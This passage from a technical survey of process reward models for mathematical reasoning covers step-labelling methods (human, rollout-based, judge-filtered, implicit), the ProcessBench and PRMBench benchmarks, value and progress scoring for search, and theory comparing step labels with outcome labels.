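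Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems from the MATH collection and used far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model based on GPT-4 generated the solutions.

The labels were positive, neutral and negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. The difference between neutral and positive is close to the distinction between feasibility and desirability. In the running example, subtracting 6 from both sides is positive, while adding 5 is at best neutral.

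However, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive in the final scores, because this gave 78.2% when the step scores were multiplied, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative, a gap of only four problems. In best-of-N, a harmless detour doesn't matter if the solution still ends in the right answer.

In an early phase of data collection, labellers built solutions one step at a time. They rated several candidate steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. These solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. For later phases, Lightman and colleagues had the model write whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

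*Let's Verify Step by Step* mostly labelled solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM). The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each of these solutions, so their labels could teach it more than labels on obvious errors. In a smaller simulation, each label chosen this way was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution.

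In best-of-N selection on MATH, the process reward model (PRM) clearly beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model (ORM), and its lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions sampled for each, the PRM answered 72.9% correctly, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The ORM and the PRM had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM instead of human labellers and trained small models on the same solutions, changing only the type of label. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. The advantage was small when there were few step labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference.

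The large PRM still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of whichever colour Alice moved. The PRM accepted this step and the wrong answer of 1/6.

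### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, especially for hard problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels derived from rollouts. A language model called the completer continues the solution several times from the step being labelled, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one.

The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach it. If three of eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, which were more convenient, and found no substantial difference with soft labels.

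The labels were checked against 160 GSM8K steps annotated by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70B completer, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, because each extra rollout is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

The next table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 256 solutions. The PRM's score for a solution is the lowest score among its steps.

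| Policy and problems | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, MATH | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

In these tests, the PRM also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had four times as much data, and because PRM800K contains solutions by a GPT-4 model, which differ from those of the open models they were scoring. The PRM's size also mattered. When a 7B PRM judged solutions from a 70B policy, the results were worse than with a simple vote.

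Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced it with OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. Suppose a solution has eight steps and goes wrong at step 7. OmegaPRM first runs rollouts from the state after step 4. Some succeed, so the error must come later. Some also succeed after step 6, but none do after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With eight rollouts per test, this takes 24 rollouts, while testing every step takes 64.

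The search assumes that rollouts never succeed after an error and that at least one always succeeds before it. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) speeds up the search. It uses the problem's difficulty to guess where the first error is and starts there. In its example, this reduces the number of tests from three to two.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them to find more errors. It prioritizes wrong solutions that branch off from states where most other rollouts succeeded, since the policy should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels.

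In the paper's main result, a Gemini Pro model improved from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems. Most of the gain came from voting, since a plain vote among 64 solutions reached 67.2%. Weighting the vote by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. The same weighting with a PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, the plain vote reached 54.7% and the vote weighted by OmegaPRM reached 58.2%.

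Developers still use rollout labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies them to software tests meant to expose bugs. It usually labels a step by comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it. Human reviewers checked 450 labels and corrected 46, about 10%. The true error rate could be higher, because reviewers may be inclined to accept a label they can already see.

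### Likely to succeed, or correct

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team built a PRM from rollout labels and found that it was poor at locating errors. They argue that a rollout label estimates a value, the probability that the completer will reach the right answer after a step, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

A completer may repair a wrong step, or fail after a correct one because the rest of the problem is too hard. If each rollout has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time. A correct step in a hard problem and a wrong step that the completer occasionally repairs could both have this 10% chance, so the labels would not distinguish them.

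To measure how well PRMs find errors, Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems. For each solution, a model identifies the first wrong step or marks all the steps correct. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on fully correct ones. A model that marks every step correct gets 0% on the flawed solutions, so its F1 is 0.

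ProcessBench also measures how often a solution with the right answer contains a wrong step. Human experts found errors in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems. On the hardest problems, a rollout that reaches the right answer is therefore weak evidence of correct reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues trained four PRMs on different labels. For best-of-8, a 7B Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven collections. The table gives the average accuracy.

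| Source of the labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels detected errors far better than the others, despite having the least training data. In best-of-8, the PRM trained on the researchers' own rollout labels scored highest of the four, but a majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, and may even lose accuracy by doing so.

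Many PRMs rarely reject solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. The original Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in 14% of them, and a PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 33%. Several open PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Under the minimum rule, these PRMs therefore often score a solution by its answer, much as an ORM would.

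Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with a judge model to get better labels without people. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked every step, and they kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs differed only marginally in best-of-8.

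Hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better after it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label teaches the PRM to give a correct step a low score just because the rest of the problem is hard. Luo and colleagues had found 70.1% accuracy for soft labels and 63.3% for hard ones on a small test set of their own, but they had not filtered their labels with a judge.

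Zhang and colleagues then released two PRMs trained with hard labels and the consensus filter. The 7B version scores 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72B version scores 78.3. The filter can't explain the whole improvement, since in the earlier experiment a model trained with it scored about 46.5, about the same as one trained on the judge's labels. The released models used a larger pool of training data, with several solutions to each of about 500,000 problems.

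A 72B process reward model (PRM) averaged 69.3% when choosing the best of eight responses, while an outcome reward model (ORM) of the same size averaged 68.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in reasoning steps, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM scored 38.9. A scorer can therefore be much better at finding errors but only slightly better at choosing correct answers.

Agreement between labellers has become a common filter. *Athena* (2025), which covers problems with images as well as text, keeps a step only if a weak and a strong completer give it the same label. This can remove correct steps from which the weak completer can't reach the right answer, and wrong steps from which only the strong one can.

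Other developers use a language model's labels alone. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a system that answers questions by searching documents, with labels written by the open model QwQ-32B. In a sample of 50 traces, human labels matched the model's 84% of the time. A second audit used a frontier model as the checker and measured agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether a thought added useful new information.

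### Scorers that write out a check

The PRMs described so far output their scores without any written reasoning, so they have to notice an error during a single pass over the text. A generative PRM writes out a check first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the process in two stages:

$$z_t\sim p_\phi(z_t\mid x,s_{1:t}),\qquad r_t=h_\psi(x,s_{1:t},z_t)$$

Here x is the problem and s₁:ₜ is the solution up to step t. The model p writes a check, z_t, which the scorer h then uses to produce the step score, r_t. For the step from 2x + 6 = 10 to 2x = 10, the check might show that subtracting 6 from both sides gives 2x = 4, so the step is wrong.

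ProcessBench gave an early sign that this could help. With only a prompt, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, far higher than the PRMs of the time. Zheng and colleagues credit its ability to reason before giving a verdict, though it was probably also better at mathematics than the small models behind those PRMs.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, a generative PRM built on a model that already produces long reasoning. It learned to write checks from about 1,000 synthetic examples, which contained about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the number in PRM800K. One likely reason it needed so few is that the underlying model could already do the mathematics and mainly had to learn to apply it to someone else's solution. ThinkPRM outperformed PRMs that score steps without writing a check, including when it guided a search.

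*GenPRM* (2025) describes a model that also checks steps with code, which makes calculations much easier to verify. The model outperformed earlier process reward models on ProcessBench and improved further with more computation per step.

*StepWiser* (2025) uses rollout labels to train a judge that writes a check before giving its verdict. The policy learns to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks, and rollouts from before and after each chunk determine whether it is labelled good. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label. The judge needs no examples of good checks, but the labels still depend on whether rollouts reach the correct answer. If the model completing the rollouts often repairs a certain kind of error, training will reward the judge for approving that error.

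Written checks make scoring take far more compute. Suppose a policy writes 64 solutions, each with eight 40-token steps, and the PRM writes a 300-token check for every step. The solutions take about 20,000 tokens and the checks about 154,000. The policy could use the tokens spent on checks to write another 480 solutions, which might help more in a vote. An ordinary PRM generates no text and needs only one pass per solution. In a tree search, the policy may also have to wait for each written check before it can continue.

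A generative PRM can use more computation when a step is hard to judge, either by writing a longer check or by writing several and taking a vote. An ordinary PRM uses the same amount of computation for a hard step as for an easy one of the same length.

### What ProcessBench and PRMBench measure

ProcessBench uses real errors made by twelve open models. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, out of a maximum of five. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark may leave out some of the hardest cases.

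*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests more kinds of faults. The researchers took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert errors into them, producing 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories. Besides false statements and contradictions, the categories include missing conditions, circular reasoning and redundant steps. The overall score combines the F1 for wrong steps with the F1 for correct ones, and random guessing scores 50.

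| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench | PRMBench, redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 31.5 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 71.5 | 63.6 | 57.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| People | Not reported | 83.8 | 80.2 |

The PRMBench figures for o1-mini come from a sample of 394 cases. With an overall score of 68.8, o1-mini tied with an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model for the highest of the 25 models. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the gap between current models and people is probably smaller.

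Newer results for PRMs are still close to these. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM again had the best overall result on ProcessBench, helped by much more step-level training data. The paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems.

The redundancy column is the most informative for search. The 72B Qwen PRM is the best PRM in the table, but it does no better than chance at recognising steps that add nothing. Its training labels marked steps only as right or wrong, so they didn't separate redundant steps from useful ones. It averages 73.9 on false statements, contradictions and similar faults. It therefore measures feasibility fairly well, but it hardly measures whether a step adds anything, which is part of desirability.

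PRMBench also shows that PRMs can be biased toward marking steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B, another open PRM, recognized 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. An average over all steps would hide this, because most steps in a solution are correct.

### Finding errors and guiding a search

A high score on either benchmark shows that a model can find errors in a finished solution. During a search, the scorer has to rank several possible next steps, many of which may be correct. Even a perfect error detector can't choose between correct steps, so the search also needs a score for desirability, such as how much a step changes the chance of success.

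If step 6 of a finished solution contradicts step 2, a prompted judge that reads the whole solution can go back and find the error in step 2. But a search has to score step 2 before step 6 exists. Scoring early steps may be difficult for some PRMs. Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detected errors less well near the start of a solution, and a large share of the errors in ProcessBench occur there.

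Unlike a benchmark, which uses a fixed set of solutions, search also favours wrong steps that the scorer overrates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that picking the step with the highest of several noisy scores can lead to a dead end even when a viable step is available.

A process reward model (PRM) with a low benchmark score may still be useful for guiding search. A PRM trained on rollouts may approve a wrong step because the policy usually recovers from it, and continuing from that step can be reasonable if only the final answer matters. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs and found almost no relation between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 results (rank correlation −0.05). However, seven models are too few to show that there is no relation, and best-of-8 only tests the choice between finished solutions.

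In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to choose after every step. The share of wrong final answers was one to two percentage points higher than when they used it to choose among complete solutions.

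## 2024 to 2026: Scoring progress towards the answer

To choose between correct steps, a search needs a measure of how much each one helps. Researchers first trained models to predict the chance of reaching the right answer from a given state, and later to predict how much a step changes that chance.

### One starting state, three possible steps

Suppose a policy is partway through a problem, and half of its rollouts from this state reach the right answer, so the state has a value of 0.50. The policy proposes three possible next steps. The first restates the question. The second introduces a new idea, such as a substitution that turns a hard equation into an easy one. The third contains an arithmetic error that the policy usually corrects later.

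| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| New idea | Yes | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Slip | No | 0.45 | −0.05 |

A correctness score rejects the slip but ranks the restatement and the new idea equally, so a search could use its whole budget on restatements. Value and progress scores both rank the new idea first and the slip only slightly below the restatement. That ranking is reasonable if only the final answer counts, because the slip lowers the policy's chance of getting it right by just five percentage points. In a proof, every line must hold, so the search would also need a correctness check.

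Value and progress rank these steps in the same order because all three start from the same state, so progress subtracts the same 0.50 from each value. The two rankings can differ only when a search compares steps from different states, as beam search does.

### Why value favours branches that were already strong

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two partial solutions in the beam. A step from the stronger solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the weaker solution raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the weaker solution.

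Suppose branch A has a value of 0.60 and branch B has a value of 0.30. The policy proposes two steps from each, and the beam keeps two of the four resulting branches.

| Step | Value | Progress | Value plus progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.66 | +0.06 | 0.72 |
| A2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| B2 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.26 |

If the beam ranks steps by value, it keeps A1 and A2, although A2 lowered the chance of success and ranks second only because branch A was already strong. If it ranks them by value plus progress, it keeps A1 and B1. Ranking by progress alone would have the opposite fault, because it ignores how likely the branch is to succeed. A step that raised the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.25 would outrank every step in the table, although three quarters of the rollouts from it would still fail.

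Keeping B1 isn't obviously better. If the values are exact and the policy now finishes each partial solution once, keeping A1 and A2 gives an 85% chance that at least one succeeds, while keeping A1 and B1 gives an 83% chance. The argument for progress depends on the search continuing, so that a branch that has just improved can improve further, and on the values being imperfect. A1 and A2 share all their earlier steps, so if the scorer overrates branch A, it probably overrates both.

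### Learned values in tree search

Estimating progress requires estimating value. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), Feng, Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict value instead of relying on rollouts. Their system, TS-LLM, borrows from AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches with a learned value function.

The value model reads a partial solution, or state, and outputs one number. It is trained on solutions that the policy generated for problems with known answers, to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and a target for each state. With Monte Carlo targets, the target for every state is the final reward of the solution it came from. If 70% of the solutions that pass through similar states succeed, the best prediction for those states is 0.7. The alternative, TD-λ (TD stands for temporal difference),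 blends the final reward with the model's own predictions for later states. This reduces noise but lets errors in those predictions spread to earlier states.

During MCTS, the predicted value of a new state goes straight back up the tree, so the policy doesn't have to finish the solution. Feng and colleagues tested the scorer with a simpler search, using a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as the policy:

| Scorer | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
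|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to predict value | 52.5% | 64.8% |

The small trained value model beat prompted GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, but its lead shrank to 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on the Game of 24 when GPT-3.5 was also the policy. One likely reason is that the value model was trained on another policy's solutions.

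The search also used about five times as many tokens as a single solution on GSM8K. At a similar token budget, a vote weighted by an outcome reward model reached 52.3%, almost the same as the search. On other tasks the search scored much higher, at 71.3% against 50.6% on the Game of 24 and 98.8% against 73.8% on chess endgames.

Feng and colleagues also tried a much deeper tree, with up to 64 steps of one token each, and used a reward model to score the finished text. Always choosing the token that the value model rated highest gave an average reward of −1.30, compared with 0.32 for ordinary generation. A version of MCTS with the same kind of value model reached 2.22. Looking ahead can therefore compensate for a value model that is unreliable when used to choose one step at a time.

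Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS\**, define a value that also takes account of how much work remains:

$$v_k=\max(v_{k-1}+w_k,\;0),\qquad w_k=\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k)$$

Here v_k is the value after step k, starting from v₀ = 0. The error score r_k is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. The reasoning distance m_k is the smallest number of further steps that the policy needs to reach the right answer. In a three-step solution without errors, the value rises from 0 to 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the second step is wrong, the distance stays at 2 and the value falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

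This quantity is closer to the share of a solution completed so far than to the probability of success. For a problem that the policy always solves, it starts at 0, while the value in TS-LLM would start at 1.

The formula also gives some credit for correct steps that make no progress. After one useful step out of three, a correct restatement leaves the distance at 2 but raises the value from 0.33 to 0.56. A second restatement raises it to 0.70, higher than the 0.67 for two useful steps.

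Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues trained one model to predict v_k directly, rather than predicting the error score and the distance separately. They built their first science labels from 11,554 questions with correct solutions, using a weak language model to add wrong next steps to the solutions. Later labels came from the search trees. A step counted as correct if any branch below it reached the right answer, and the shortest such branch gave the distance. They retrained both the value model and the policy in each round. After one round, the search did not consistently beat voting on MATH at the same token budget, but after further rounds it reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for voting.

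Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, predict the optimal value, which is the expected success if the best possible steps follow. They add it to a score for the steps taken so far:

$$f(s)=g(s)+\lambda h(s)$$

This has the form of A*, except that the search picks the state with the highest total. The first term, g, combines the rewards of earlier steps. The second term, h, is the highest predicted optimal value among the policy's six candidate next steps, and λ sets its weight.

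Wang, Deng and colleagues describe three ways to label the optimal value. A model can learn from its own earlier predictions for the next state, a stronger language model can complete the solution, or the policy can sample many rollouts and take the best result. They found the last method the most effective and robust. A right answer has a reward of 1, so this method gives a label of 1 whenever at least one rollout succeeds, like Math-Shepherd's hard label.

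In the earlier example, after any of the three steps, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, so the restatement, the new idea and the slip would nearly always get the same label. Such labels can distinguish between steps on problems the policy rarely solves, but not on problems it solves half the time.

### Process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

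$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here s is the state before step a. V is the chance that policy π reaches the right answer from that state, and Q is its chance after taking the step. The state before a step is the text up to the end of the previous step, so V equals the previous step's Q. The advantage has the same difference form as potential-based shaping, so the advantages of all the steps add up to the last value minus the first.

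Their search ranks steps by a sum of value and progress, but it measures the two under different policies:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The base policy π writes the steps. The prover policy μ only measures progress, by trying to finish the solution from the points before and after each step. The weight α sets how heavily progress counts. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict the prover's advantage, so the search itself needs no rollouts.

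The base policy is often a poor prover. If it almost never solves a problem, its chance of success is close to zero before and after nearly every step, so nearly every step shows almost no progress. In reinforcement learning, its own advantages also add nothing, because standard methods already calculate them from final outcomes.

A very strong prover has the opposite problem. If it can solve the question from any state, its success rate stays at 1 after a restatement, a new idea, or a mistake that it always corrects, so all three steps have zero progress.

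The base policy provides a convenient set of provers. A best-of-K prover samples K solutions from that policy and returns the one that an outcome reward model rates highest. If the reward model always rates correct solutions above incorrect ones, a base success rate of Q becomes 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The next table applies this formula to three steps, each from a problem of different difficulty.

| Base policy's chance, before and after | Progress, K = 1 | Progress, K = 4 | Progress, K = 32 |
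|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Sampling more solutions (a larger K) makes progress easier to see on hard problems but hides it on easy ones. No single K is best for every problem, although K = 4 is a fair compromise in this table.

Setlur and colleagues prove a more general condition for training with a simplified update rule. The guaranteed improvement of the base policy grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps that the base policy proposes, and shrinks if the prover and the base policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. They call a prover complementary if the variance is high and the disagreement is limited. The prover does not have to be the better problem solver, so a weaker model can help a stronger one.

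Their experiments with Gemma 2 models on MATH fit this account. With the 2B model as the base policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. When the provers were other models, the 9B prover worked best for the 2B policy and the 27B prover for the 9B policy. But for the 27B policy, the 9B prover worked better than the 27B one.

To collect training data, the prover writes complete "seed" solutions and then several rollouts from each point in them. With a small budget, devoting more of it to seeds worked better because seeds cover more kinds of steps. With a larger budget, extra rollouts from each point helped more because they made the labels less noisy.

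Beam search with PAVs improved accuracy by more than 8% over best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The paper's abstract gives the gain in compute efficiency as 1.5 to 5 times, but the results section gives it as ten times for the 2B and 9B models and five times for the 27B model, measured against best-of-128. The comparison with best-of-N changes both the search method and the score. Beam search guided by the base policy's value alone is a closer control, and adding progress to that value made the search about eight times as efficient.

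Setlur and colleagues also used the scores to train the policy, which gave over 7% higher accuracy than training on outcomes alone and about six times the sample efficiency. When they used a strong prover's values as rewards instead of its advantages, the resulting policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover is still very likely to succeed from a restated question, so restating it has a high value despite making no progress.

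PAVs must still be trained to predict scores, and their prediction errors limit the search. The best prover may also change as the base policy improves. Setlur and colleagues kept the prover fixed during training and left choosing provers automatically as an open problem.

### Learning from pairs of steps

Progress is a difference between two estimates, so it has the noise of both. In the earlier example, eight rollouts before the new idea and eight after it would give a progress estimate of +0.30 with a standard error of about 0.23. For the slip, the standard error would be about 0.25, five times the size of the true change. These estimates are too rough to use as exact labels, but the new idea would still usually score higher than the slip.

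*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains its scorer on such comparisons. At each step, the policy writes a sentence of reasoning and some Python code, and MCTS keeps only steps whose code runs. Each search pass adds 1 to the total of every step on its path if the final answer is right, and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's estimated value is its total divided by its number of visits.

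Guan and colleagues then select two steps with the highest values and two with the lowest from the same state. The good steps must lead to a right answer and the bad ones to a wrong answer. The four possible pairs train a process preference model, whose loss for one pair is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})$$

Here r is the model's score for a step, between −1 and 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If the good step scores 0.6 and the bad one 0.2, the loss is 0.51. Swapping the scores raises it to 0.91. The loss doesn't depend on the gap between the steps' estimated values, so noise in those estimates affects training only if it puts a step in the wrong group.

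Both steps in a pair start from the same state, so preferring the step with the higher value also means preferring the one that makes more progress. But these pairs don't train the model to compare steps from different states. Only the pairs for the final step do, because they compare whole solutions that may have differed from the start. This limitation matters less in MCTS than in beam search, because the MCTS selection rule compares steps from the same state.

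Guan and colleagues compared their preference model with a scorer trained on the values themselves and with an outcome reward model:

| Problems | Outcome model, best-of-N | Trained on values, MCTS | Trained on pairs, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1% | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| College Math | 55.5% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.0% |

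Training on pairs was better on all of these and on the two other collections tested, but by at most 3.3 points. The largest gain, on AIME, is one problem out of 30. The outcome model was much further behind, although it also used a different search method.

The whole system raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8% to 89.4% on MATH over four rounds, with eight traces per problem. Part of this gain came from retraining the policy, which reached 78.4% without any search. A better test of the scorer keeps the policy fixed at its first-round version, which solved 69.6% alone. Search raised this to 75.2% with the first preference model, which was trained on values from only eight search passes per problem, and to 87.0% with the fourth.

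### Reading step rewards from a likelihood ratio

The methods so far estimate values for individual steps before training a scorer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes an implicit process reward model, which learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong. It defines the reward of a solution y to a problem x through two language models, up to a constant factor:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

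The reference model π_ref stays fixed, while training changes π_θ so that correct solutions get high rewards and wrong ones get low rewards. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum over tokens. Adding up the terms for one step gives that step's reward, even though no one has labelled the step.

If the trained model gives a step a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the step's reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the trained model gives it 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.03, the reward is about −1.10. Unusual wording makes a step improbable under both models, and much of that effect cancels out when the reward compares them. Plain likelihood, one of the scores in Reasoning via Planning, does not correct for unusual wording in this way.

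The sum up to any point also has a meaning. For a partial solution y_≤t, the following holds exactly:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)}\mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. The running sum of rewards is the logarithm of this average, so it is a kind of value under the reference model. This value differs from an ordinary average because the exponential gives more weight to continuations with high rewards. The reward for a single step is the change in this value, so it measures progress.

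In the paper's tests on MATH, implicit models outperformed the baselines, especially when trained with cross-entropy loss. They also took less work to develop. Adding solutions to each problem helped more than adding problems. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the models further, possibly because those labels come from the final answers of rollouts and may have added little information to the outcome data. Human judgements of correctness could still help.

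*A Survey of Process Reward Models* uses "implicit PRM" more broadly, for any method that derives step rewards without step labels, including systems that judge their own reasoning.

### When step labels are no better than final outcomes

Implicit models raise the theoretical question of whether step labels contain anything that a learner can't recover from enough final outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, step labels have no significant statistical advantage over final outcomes.

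Their learner has a fixed set of past traces and knows only the total reward of each. It looks for step rewards whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, and then uses them to judge a new policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times:

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

H is the number of steps, |D| is the number of traces and |R| is the number of reward functions that the learner considers, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over every step in every state, of how often the new policy takes that step to how often the old one did. If the new policy often takes a step that is rare in the data, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

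This condition is mild in some tasks. For example, a task might have ten choices in a row, each with two options that lead to the same next state. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first option, the new policy takes each step twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But the old policy produced this exact sequence only once in 1,024 traces. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from outcomes required good coverage of whole traces, which would replace the 2 with 1,024.

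The proof relies on different traces passing through the same state. What follows that state doesn't depend on how a trace reached it, so any beginning can occur with any ending. If the learned rewards were often wrong by varying amounts before or after the state, some combinations would have the wrong total. Matching the totals therefore also limits the errors in each part.

Language models usually don't meet this condition in a useful way. Their state is all the text so far, so two traces with different beginnings never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole traces. In the example, C would then be 1,024. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak for the set-up that most reasoning searches use.

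The result also ignores factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, H. In the bound, the number of traces needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, which is 1,000 for ten steps, although a better method might need far fewer traces. The result applies only to data collected in advance.

Labelling every reasoning step takes more work than labelling only the outcome. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Labelling every step takes 12 judgements per case, compared with one for the outcome.

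Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage of any policy is a valid step reward, because the policy that maximises it also maximises the true reward. This isn't true of values. In one constructed task, the policy that maximises them earns less than the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

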